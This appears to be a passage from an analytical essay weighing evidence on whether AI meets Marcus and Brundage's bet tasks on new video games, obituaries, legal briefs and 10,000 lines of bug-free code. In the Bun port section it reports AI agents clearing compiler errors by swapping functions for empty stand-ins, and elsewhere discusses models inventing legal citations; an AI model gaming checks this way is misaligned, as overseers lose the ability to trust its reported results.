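In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than humans, even on games it could solve. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

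OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. A tester could get that score by completing every level with about 44 percent more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and abandoning others. Astra did far better than the ordinary adult Marcus and Brundage had in mind for Task 4, at least on this type of game.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in its own compressed notation. In one game, it wrote instructions to extend one coloured mechanism to length three, retract another to two, and then shorten the first to one. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it built a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the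 patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize noted that the human testers had no such tools, so those results measure the model and its tools together. Marcus could reasonably call that arrangement neurosymbolic.

### Why grid games may not stand for commercial ones

ARC Prize argued in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that its games isolate demands that real tasks also make, such as coping with novelty and planning under ambiguity. This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a test of learning, but a system that passes may still be unable to play a commercial game, because the designers deliberately removed many of the other difficulties. Their games have no time pressure, no three-dimensional space to look around and no story, and people can finish most of them within minutes. The same action in the same situation always has the same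 result. ARC Prize acknowledges that the format is tightly bounded and that saturating the benchmark isn't proof of AGI.

Commercial games are in some respects easier than the games in ARC-AGI-3. They usually explain their controls, and they rely on conventions that appear often in a model's training data, such as keys that open doors. A system might therefore do badly on ARC-AGI-3 and still learn the basics of an ordinary card game.

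An experiment in *DiG-bench* (2026), a study of how AI discovers the rules of games, shows how much the format can matter. The researchers wrote five text games that imitated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. In March, a preview version of the same model had scored 0.40 percent on ARC-AGI-3 itself. In the text games, people also no longer needed fewer steps than the model.

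This suggests that seeing and reasoning about the grid was a large part of the difficulty. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues instead that perception was not the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve a grid game when it had the right handcrafted strategy. Both results have weaknesses. The text versions could not reproduce inherently spatial puzzles, and they imitated public games, which are easier than the private ones that produced the 0.40 percent. The handcrafted strategy shows that a model can cope with the grid when someone has told it what to look for, but a model exploring alone may find that much harder. For Task 4, a system's success in one visual format is therefore uncertain evidence of how it would do in another.

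### Commercial games

In the same July article, OpenAI listed several commercial games that GPT-5.6 Sol had played:

| Game | What GPT-5.6 Sol did | Help it had |
|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon FireRed* | Beat the game | Vision-only harness |
| *Slay the Spire* | Beat the game | Codex, operating the computer |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | Beat a randomised daily challenge | Codex |
| *Baba Is You* | Beat the first stages | Not described |

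OpenAI chose these examples to show its model in a good light, but outsiders shared the runs and streamed the first two, so they are better evidence than a company's private demonstration.

The *Pokémon* run is an impressive feat of persistence, because the game takes a person dozens of hours and the player has to remember where to go next. A harness can read a character's exact position and a map of the surroundings from the game's memory and pass them to the model as text, which removes much of the work. This run was "vision-only", so GPT-5.6 Sol had to rely on the picture. But *FireRed* came out in 2004, and the model may have learned from the many walkthroughs online, so the run is little evidence that it could learn a new game in a few hours.

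*Slay the Spire 2* is much closer to the wording of Task 4. It came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training data ends. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, showed the model beating a daily challenge, which has random conditions set for that day and takes more than the basics to win. Still, the game is a sequel, and a model trained on material about the original would already have learned most of the ideas. OpenAI also didn't report how many attempts the model needed, how long it took or whether it could look up advice online, all of which a judge would want to know.

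*Baba Is You* is useful for the other half of the task. The player changes the rules of each level by pushing words around, so that a wall may stop being solid or a rock may become the goal. Original puzzles for such a game would be easy to commission. Beating the early levels is a start, but their solutions have been published for years, and the later levels are notoriously difficult.

All four games, like the 135 in ARC-AGI-3, let the player think for as long as necessary. The evidence for Task 4 therefore comes almost entirely from games without time pressure, and the best scores are on a benchmark designed not to test reflexes.

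On a strict reading, AI has not yet passed Task 4, because "almost any new video game" has to include racing games, shooters and other real-time games. A lenient judge could accept what a typical adult manages in an evening, and many adults make little progress in an unfamiliar shooter. Astra would then have a strong case on puzzle and strategy games, which it already learns faster than the people who tested them. The judges would still need results from a varied set of new commercial games, including some that run in real time, before they could fairly award Brundage the task.

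## Biographies, obituaries and legal briefs without invented facts

Tasks 3 and 5 each require good writing based on real facts or cases. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail the other, for example by writing a moving obituary that includes a job the person never held, or a dull brief in which every citation is correct.

### What the wording forbids

Task 3 is to write "engaging brief biographies and obituaries" without "obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources". A later amendment requires both to match *New York Times* obituaries in length and quality. Marcus and Brundage called it a clarification, but it makes the task harder. Under the original wording, a lively page about a local teacher might have passed. A *Times* obituary often runs to a thousand words or more and has to explain to readers who never met the subject why that person's life mattered.

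Task 5 is to write "cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". A brief is a written argument to a court, which lawyers support by citing decisions in earlier cases. A brief that cites one invented case fails the task even if no reader would notice, whereas Task 3 allows inventions that aren't obvious.

Task 5 rules out only invented cases, however, and a brief can cite a real decision for something the court never said. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this is hallucination too, because a claim with a real citation is reliable only if the source supports it. The judges don't have to settle the definition, because a brief that rests on decisions that don't support it isn't cogent and so fails the task anyway.

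Neither task includes the phrase "with little or no human involvement". But the bet is about what AI systems can do, so a brief that passes only after a lawyer removes the fake cases shouldn't count.

### Why models invent cases

A legal citation has a regular form, with the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a year. A model trained on thousands of briefs can produce that form easily, whether or not the case exists.

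Training and testing often make this worse. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, summarises Kalai and colleagues' argument that the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Lawyers face nearly the opposite incentives, since a missing citation means another search, while a fake one can bring a fine.

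Demir tested how models behave when the right answer is missing. He used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions in which the reader must pick the holding (the point of law) for which the court cited a case. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six generative LLMs still chose a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. Most were small, cheap models, and he ran them with little or no reasoning, so the strongest systems might do better. But this mistake matters in a brief, because the model picks the closest authority it can find when it should report that there is none.

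### How often they do it

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) is one of several recent papers that still quote a 2024 study of chatbots. According to the paper, the chatbots hallucinated on 58 percent (GPT-4) to 88 percent (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. Those figures are too old to use for the bet, and answering questions about a given case is a different task from choosing cases for a brief.

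*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) came closer to Task 5. The researchers gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, asking for documents like those in which courts had found fake citations. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked them all in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number.

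Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, which made them harder to check.

This is good evidence that newer models don't automatically invent fewer cases, but weaker evidence about Task 5, because Liu and colleagues deliberately tested the default models available with a free account. The judges would see briefs written by stronger models in a harness that checks the citations first.

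### What the rates mean for a whole brief

If a system has a 1 percent chance of inventing each citation and the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of containing no invented ones. For 90 percent of such briefs to have none, the chance of inventing each citation has to fall to 0.35 percent. The next table applies the same calculation to the rates that Liu and colleagues measured and to some lower ones.

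| Chance of inventing each citation | Clean briefs, 10 citations | Clean briefs, 30 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 6% | almost 0% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 51% | 13% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 88% | 69% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.35% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |

Errors probably aren't independent. A model that has learned little about maritime law may invent five cases in one maritime brief and none in the next ten briefs on contracts. At the same average error rate, this clustering would leave more briefs free of errors. In the extreme case, a 1 percent error rate could mean that one brief in a hundred is entirely fake and the other 99 have no errors.

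The judges' choice of pass mark matters even more. In a test of 20 briefs with 30 citations each, they might accept a system if at least 18 briefs are clean. A system that produces clean briefs 95 percent of the time would usually pass, and to do that it needs 99.83 percent of its citations to be real. If the judges require all 20 briefs to be clean, all 600 citations must be real. To have a 90 percent chance of that, the system can invent no more than about one citation in 5,700.

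No model in the study by Liu and colleagues came close to that level. A system can reach it only if it can find out which cases exist from a source other than the model's training.

### Searching, looking up and checking again

The usual remedy is retrieval. Before the model writes, software searches a legal database and puts the relevant decisions into the context window so that the model can work from their text. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) suggests why this helps. A law graduate checked the sources in AI answers and found that 66.9 percent of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8 percent of the laws. Adding the law to the prompt lowered the rate for every model.

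Retrieval doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, although some sellers had promised hallucination-free tools. In the paper's 2024 version, the best tool answered 65 percent of queries accurately, and Westlaw's answered 42 percent. These figures don't belong in the table above because they rate whole answers and count errors about what real sources say.

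They are also out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the researchers tested neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor CoCounsel, which Westlaw released that August. But in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

A harness can also check citations after the model has written them. To catch invented cases, a program looks up each citation and deletes it if the name and number don't match a real decision. The lookup involves no guessing, so with a complete database it should remove nearly all invented cases.

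Free legal databases are incomplete. The test set that Liu and colleagues used for AI checkers contained 132 correct citations that couldn't be found in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of them as fake, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues more generally that reported rates of legal hallucination depend on how much the reference database covers. The judges should therefore use a commercial database to check anything that appears invented before failing a brief.

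In the same test, the checkers received excerpts from briefs and had to find errors the researchers had planted. GPT-5, with search tools and up to 30 steps per excerpt, found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged contained one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of the passages it flagged contained one.

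For a system that writes its own briefs, missed errors are much worse than false alarms, because a false alarm only means searching again or citing a different case. More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it ran out of steps. Its limit was 30, and the bet's cost ceiling would pay for far more.

A second model can check the work of the first. Suppose the first invents 1 percent of its citations and the second catches 90 percent of those. Only 0.1 percent of citations would then be invented, and 97 percent of briefs with 30 citations would have none. This works less well if both models make the same mistakes. In one of Demir's examples, all six generative models chose the same wrong holding. He also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option and don't write text, and three of them correctly answered that none applied.

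Demir then accepted an answer only when a generative model and a decision model agreed. This halved the number of wrong citations but sent more passages to a person for review. The most cautious decision model also rejected 26.2 percent of the passages that had a correct holding.

### Real cases, wrongly described

Checking whether a real decision supports a claim is much harder. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested models on corrupted versions of genuine citations from court opinions and briefs. When the correct case was replaced with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors. When only the page number was changed, they caught 37 to 61 percent in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was about the same topic. Telling the models to verify support at the cited page helped, but also made them reject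 more valid citations.

A wrong page number is usually a minor fault, and some of the altered pages may still have supported the claim. Three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time. His results show that models confuse relevance with support, but the results overstate how often this would ruin a brief.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models given a whole opinion from New York's highest court could tell if it supported a one-line claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best model reached 97 percent accuracy on 3,396 claims. The models identified contradictions more reliably than claims the opinion didn't address, and they did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent that wasn't in the opinion. An AI system wrote the claims, so real briefs may contain subtler errors.

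### Court filings with fake cases

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. The documented cases include judges' own orders.

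404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* describes a dispute in which lawyers for both sides cited cases that didn't exist. The judge cancelled the trial, disqualified all four lawyers, fined each between $1,000 and $3,500, and barred two of them from the court for two years.

These cases are strong evidence that people file AI-written work without checking it, but the count can't measure what the best system can do. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have written with AI, so we can't calculate what share contain fake cases. If the number of AI-written filings grew tenfold and that share fell by half, the count would still rise fivefold.

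The tracker also includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. Courts don't report briefs in which AI made no mistakes, and some fake cases probably go unnoticed. Many of the people involved have no lawyer, and Liu and colleagues say that their share has risen every year. These people are likely to use a free chatbot and lack access to a commercial database. A judge of the bet who used the tracker to score Task 5 would mostly be measuring careless use of ordinary products.

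### Are the briefs cogent and persuasive?

"Cogent" and "persuasive" need different tests. A specialist can check whether a brief is cogent by going line by line to see if its conclusions follow from the facts and the law. The only way to find out whether it persuades readers is to give it to them.

The closest published trial to Task 5 is probably the one described in *GenAI as an International Lawyer* (Charlotin and Ridi, 2025). Charlotin and Ridi had Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o write ten memorials, or full written pleadings, for the Jessup moot court, a student competition in international law. With the organisers' permission, they entered the memorials anonymously, and the competition's judges scored them without knowing that AI had written them. The memorials consistently received average to superior scores, and some got near-perfect ratings, but the judges also noted factual errors, invented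 citations and superficial analysis.

By 2025, AI could already write pleadings that impressed competition judges, but it still failed the requirement not to invent facts. The models in that trial are now old, but law students set a lower standard than experienced advocates, and a moot problem comes with a tidy set of facts.

Other blind comparisons also favour AI, but on easier work. In a study led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford, law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' 75 percent of the time and flagged them as potentially misleading or harmful far less often, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) reports that the 16 professors wrote 40 representative questions for contracts courses and that the answers were short. Unlike a short answer to a student, a legal brief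 may have to sustain an argument over 30 pages against an opponent's attacks.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions for its report *VLAIR*. According to a summary on Xira, the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, averaged 71 percent for accuracy, and the AI products scored 79 to 81 percent. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key companies didn't take part and that at least one company took part but kept its results private.

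LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that in a separate contest with 30 contract-drafting tasks, lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7 percent of the time and the best AI tool 73.3 percent. Neither contest tested briefs, but both make it hard to defend a strict reading under which AI must be right every time, at least on points other than invented cases.

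Controlled trials of people working with AI are indirect evidence. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal work with Vincent AI (a retrieval tool), with OpenAI's o1-preview (a reasoning model) or without AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives details from an earlier version of the paper, with 127 students and six assignments. In four of the six, o1-preview raised quality by about 10 to 28 percent and Vincent AI by 8 to 15 percent. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with three for Vincent AI. These results are a good argument for a harness that combines the reasoning model's stronger analysis with the retrieval tool's more reliable sourcing.

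AI may help weak writers more than strong ones. In a second trial, with about 100 students, AI improved the synthesis of legal materials by 50 to 70 percent, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. When all the students later used AI to revise a memo, those with weaker drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse.

This fits the opinion of Myron Moskovitz, who directs a firm of appeal specialists. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* (2026), he wrote that AI can produce well-researched and logically organised appellate briefs, but that experienced lawyers are still better at strategy, persuasion and anticipating how judges will react. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he is also better placed than most people to judge.

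### A test for Task 5, and its standing

The bet's judges could run a blind comparison on twenty new disputes, in which the system competes against practising lawyers and retired judges score the briefs. The system and the lawyers could each argue both sides of every dispute, so that a strong case doesn't make a weak brief look better. The score sheet for OCLRE's *2026 Moot Court Competition* (2026) would be a sensible starting point, since its instructions are to concentrate on legal analysis and persuasiveness more than on typos and citations. A separate team would check that every cited case exists and supports the claim.

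People should do the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with the official committee's for LLM-written answers to a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o and the committee roughly agreed about style, but GPT-4o gave much higher marks for legal substance and overlooked many weaknesses that the committee found. For *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark of help with legal briefs, however, reviewers rated an AI judge's assessments above those of human assessors, though the researchers suspected that some of their human raters had used AI to do the work.

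On a strict reading, AI hasn't passed Task 5, because nobody has published a trial in which a current system wrote a long run of full briefs that were all persuasive and free of invented cases. On a lenient reading, the task looks feasible, because old models' pleadings already scored well in blind grading, and a database lookup can remove the invented cases that spoiled them. A careful team could build such a system well within the cost ceiling. The hardest problem would be avoiding citations to real cases that don't support the argument, a mistake lawyers also make.

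### Obituaries and the meaning of "obvious"

Evidence for Task 3 is much harder to find. Researchers have studied legal citations closely because courts punish mistakes and anyone can look up a case, but there is no comparable register of biographical facts.

Min and colleagues' FActScore is a partial substitute. It breaks a text into individual facts and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. This suits biographies of famous people, but many people who get *Times* obituaries had no detailed Wikipedia page while alive. FActScore also doesn't measure whether anyone would want to read the text.

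Suppose an obituary contains 60 checkable facts, each with a 99 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, only 55 percent of such obituaries will have no mistakes. Task 3 excludes only obvious hallucinations, so if one error in five is obvious, 89 percent will pass.

The judges therefore have to decide who must find an error obvious. Any reader would notice that someone had graduated before he was born, but only a colleague might notice that he had never worked in Chicago. The words "grounded in reliable sources" suggest a middle standard, under which an error counts if a fact-checker with the same sources would catch it quickly. By that standard, an AI system that repeats a newspaper's mistake about a birthplace has not hallucinated, even though the statement is false. The *Times* publishes corrections to its own obituaries, so a lenient judge could allow an occasional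 error.

In an article for Poynter, an obituary writer for the *Tampa Bay Times* recalled an early failure, a garbled and apparently AI-generated obituary on Microsoft's MSN portal whose headline called the dead man "useless". The writer still saw a place for AI in the plain notices that grieving families have to write, which list dates, relatives and jobs. The amendment sets a much higher standard than those notices require.

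For a fair test, the judges could commission obituaries of twenty people who died in the past month and were known in their field but not famous. The system and several professional obituary writers would get the same file of articles, public records and interview transcripts. The file should include traps, such as two conflicting birth dates and an article about someone else with the same name. Fact-checkers would count the errors, and experienced editors would rate the writing blind, alongside *Times* obituaries of similar people.

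Obituary writers phone relatives and former colleagues and decide what to ask them, so giving the AI completed interviews would remove part of the job. A strict judge could require the AI to conduct the interviews itself. But under the bet's wording, the AI only has to write the obituary, so supplying the interviews seems fair.

Studies of other factual prose have found mixed results on quality. The law professors in Nyarko's study preferred AI explanations, but in *LitReview Arena* (2026), a comparison of literature reviews, experts ranked the human drafts first. An AI judge reversed the order. For overall usefulness, it rated the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 on a chess-style scale, where a gap that large means it would pick the AI draft almost every time. If the bet's judges used an AI system to rate obituaries, the ratings might mostly reflect that system's bias toward AI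 prose.

Getting the facts right should be easier in Task 3 than in Task 5, since the terms tolerate small errors and a system can check each sentence against a file. The amendment makes the writing harder, because a good *Times* obituary depends on choosing the few details that show what a person was like. Even so, an obituary is a far smaller job than the book-length non-fiction in Task 7. A current system with good sources could probably match a competent obituary writer's ordinary work, which would be enough on a lenient reading. A strict reading would require editors to rate its obituaries as highly as those in the *Times*, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

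## Ten thousand lines of bug-free code

Task 6 requires an AI system to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a natural-language specification or by talking to a non-expert. Marcus and Brundage don't count gluing together existing libraries. If a judge takes the wording literally, one bug is enough to fail the task, whereas an obituary with a small mistake can still pass Task 3.

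### What the wording requires

Because of the "or", a system could pass without dealing with a non-expert, by working from a specification that an expert wrote in ordinary language. That would make the job much easier, because experts know which details matter. A dentist who wants a booking system may not think to mention that two patients can't use the same chair at once. If the finished program allows this, the dentist will call it a bug, even though the program does everything she described. A system that works with non-experts therefore also has to ask about details they may leave out.

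The judges should define a bug before they test anything. A sensible definition would cover any behaviour that contradicts the specification or that nearly every user would consider wrong. The task doesn't mention speed or style, so the judges should probably ignore style, and ignore speed unless the program is too slow to use.

The judges also have to interpret the ban on gluing libraries together. Nearly every program relies on an operating system and its language's standard library, so a complete ban would make no sense. A strict judge could allow only those, while a lenient one could also allow libraries that careful programmers never write themselves, such as those for encryption, and count only the lines the system wrote.

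### Why 10,000 lines can be easy or hard

The reader of Marcus and Brundage's post who called Task 6 underspecified claimed that 10,000 lines of Prolog code can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol. Even if that's an exaggeration, a judge can't infer much about a program from its length alone.

AI-written programs show the same problem. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a kernel (the core of an operating system) compatible with Windows NT. The kernel started up in an emulator and passed all its self-tests. Few programmers can write a kernel, but this one has only about 5,100 lines, roughly half the number Task 6 requires.

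*The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* compares OpenClaw, a program that connects to services such as Telegram and Gmail, with an alternative called NanoClaw. OpenClaw has about half a million lines of code, mostly AI-generated, and NanoClaw has about 500. NanoClaw stays short because an AI model adds each connection when a user asks for it.

A system could also reach 10,000 lines by repeating itself. So the judges should choose programs that good programmers couldn't write properly in far fewer than 10,000 lines, and ignore the length of the system's code.

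### "Bug-free" in numbers

Programmers often measure software quality in bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* gives an industry average of roughly 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered software, and about 0.5 for released Microsoft products. These figures are decades old, and people count bugs in different ways, so they are only a rough guide.

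At 0.5 bugs per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has five bugs on average. If bugs occur independently, the chance that it has none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. The next table applies the same formula to other rates.

| Bugs per 1,000 lines | Average number in 10,000 lines | Chance of no bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | almost 0% |
| 1 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
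| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

To have a 90 percent chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, a system can average only about one bug per 95,000 lines, nearly 50 times better than the Microsoft figure. For a 95 percent chance, it can average only about one per 195,000. In practice, bugs are concentrated in harder programs, so at the same average rate, more programs would be bug-free than the table suggests.

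Testing can't show that a program has no bugs. Suppose programs have five bugs on average and testers find each one with 80 percent probability. The testers will find no bugs in about 2 percent of the programs, but only 37 percent of those will be free of bugs.

### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification can give a much stronger guarantee. Someone writes a precise mathematical specification, and a proof assistant checks a proof that the code always satisfies it. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published its proof in 2009, after some 20 person-years of work that included developing the tools.

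The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C, so one of the strongest candidates for a bug-free program is too short for Task 6. Klein and colleagues also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. And a proof can't show that the specification describes what people want.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues found good evidence for the value of proofs when they tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. In 2011, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including many in the widely used GCC and LLVM. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover.

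If AI could write such proofs cheaply, it might satisfy even a strict reading of "bug-free". But most non-experts can't read a formal specification. The system would have to write one based on the dentist's wishes, and the proof wouldn't show whether it had misunderstood them. The two best-documented AI projects relied on tests and reviews, without a proof of correctness.

### A C compiler from scratch

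One of them, from February 2026, comes fairly close to the wording of Task 6. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, so this is a company's account of its own model, but he published the code and a frank list of the compiler's faults.

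Each agent claimed a job, such as handling "if" statements, by writing a small file, so that two agents wouldn't do the same work. It then merged its changes with everyone else's and picked another job. No agent was in charge. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so even a strict judge should accept that they didn't glue libraries together. One agent's job was to merge duplicated code, because LLMs often reimplement existing functions.

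Carlini asked in natural language for an optimising compiler, compatible with GCC and able to compile Linux, and specified some of its internal design. The agents then worked without his active intervention, but he put most of his effort into designing their tests and working environment. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he had to add stricter automatic checks.

GCC also gave the agents correct results to check against. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files that the new compiler had compiled. A non-expert couldn't have designed this test, and most new software has no trusted equivalent to compare it with.

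The compiler was far from bug-free. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a working program, were still somewhat buggy. It relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. It couldn't compile every project, and even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded.

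Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But Carlini himself wrote that the compiler wasn't yet a drop-in replacement for a real one, so it also falls short on a lenient reading, which asks for software that works as well as good professional code.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

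Three months later, Jarred Sumner got much closer to professional quality, but on a task less like Marcus and Brundage's. He used AI to port Bun, a popular toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the port took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

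Sumner works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so he had an interest in reporting success. But Bun's code is public, and other companies have tried the result.

He wanted to leave Zig because it makes programmers release memory by hand. Bun kept crashing or wasting memory because its code released it too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

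Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents translated all 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

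None of the code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through Bun's existing tests. On one version of Linux, those tests numbered 60,624 and made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, without skipping or deleting any. The AI cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices, well within the bet's limit.

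Sumner watched the agents' output, compared much of the old and new code himself, and changed the instructions whenever the process went wrong. At one point, the agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the affected functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and corrected this, but the dentist with the booking system probably wouldn't have.

The port has worked well in use. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found independent evidence of this in his installed copy, which contained the names of 563 Rust files. Prisma, which runs its customers' applications on Bun, had problems with memory leaks and connections that didn't recover after a pause. Prisma tested the Rust version on the same failures and reported that the new version handled them perfectly.

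### How many bugs the port had

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that the port had broken, and had fixed them all. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig command always ran, but its Rust counterpart ran only in the developers' test version, so a feature for updating web pages during development worked there but failed for some users.

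Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have a 70 percent chance of containing none. The rate is very good by human standards, but much worse than one per 95,000 lines.

It also understates the faults in the AI's code, because it includes only those that someone had noticed and that the original didn't have. The agents copied at least one old bug from the original. After the port, automated tests ran Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret code and data files) 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes.

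More regressions appeared after Bun's developers released the Rust version to the public on 20 August, in *Bun 1.4* (2026). Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for 202 issues and labelled at least 14 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. These included network requests that timed out too early and a folder-deletion command that failed. The notes don't identify the port as the cause, and version 1.4 also introduced many new features. If the port caused all 14, the rate rises to one regression per 16,000 lines, and the chance that a 10,000-line program has none falls to 54 percent.

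The larger problem for Brundage is that a port leaves out much of what makes Task 6 hard. The Zig code already defined what Bun should do in almost every situation, so the agents didn't have to interpret a vague request. They could find their mistakes by running the existing tests. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and could tell a correct translation from one that only looked correct. Success under these conditions is strong evidence that AI can write huge amounts of good code, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what a non-expert needs.

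### Non-experts, benchmarks and forecasts

Experts have directed other large projects too. Yellow's *702,000 Lines, 65 Roadmap Items, Two Weeks* describes a developer who bet Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that one person using AI agents could build software for the network's 2030 plans. The developer produced 702,000 lines in two weeks, and the program synchronised with the real network. Buterin called it "quite an impressive experiment" but listed significant caveats.

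People who can't program also build applications with AI, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that the code has no bugs. The owner of a small online shop can see whether the checkout page works, but may not notice that strangers can read the customer list. People are also more likely to publish projects that work, so a judge can't tell how reliably AI succeeds without knowing how many similar attempts failed.

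Coding benchmarks count failures as well as successes, but they usually set much smaller tasks. SWE-bench, one of the best known, gives a model a real bug report and the project's existing code, then runs tests on the repair. People have already written most of the program, and the repair is often a few lines long. The score also depends on the tests, which can reject correct repairs if they are too narrow and accept faulty ones if they are incomplete. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can build a complete program from a description.

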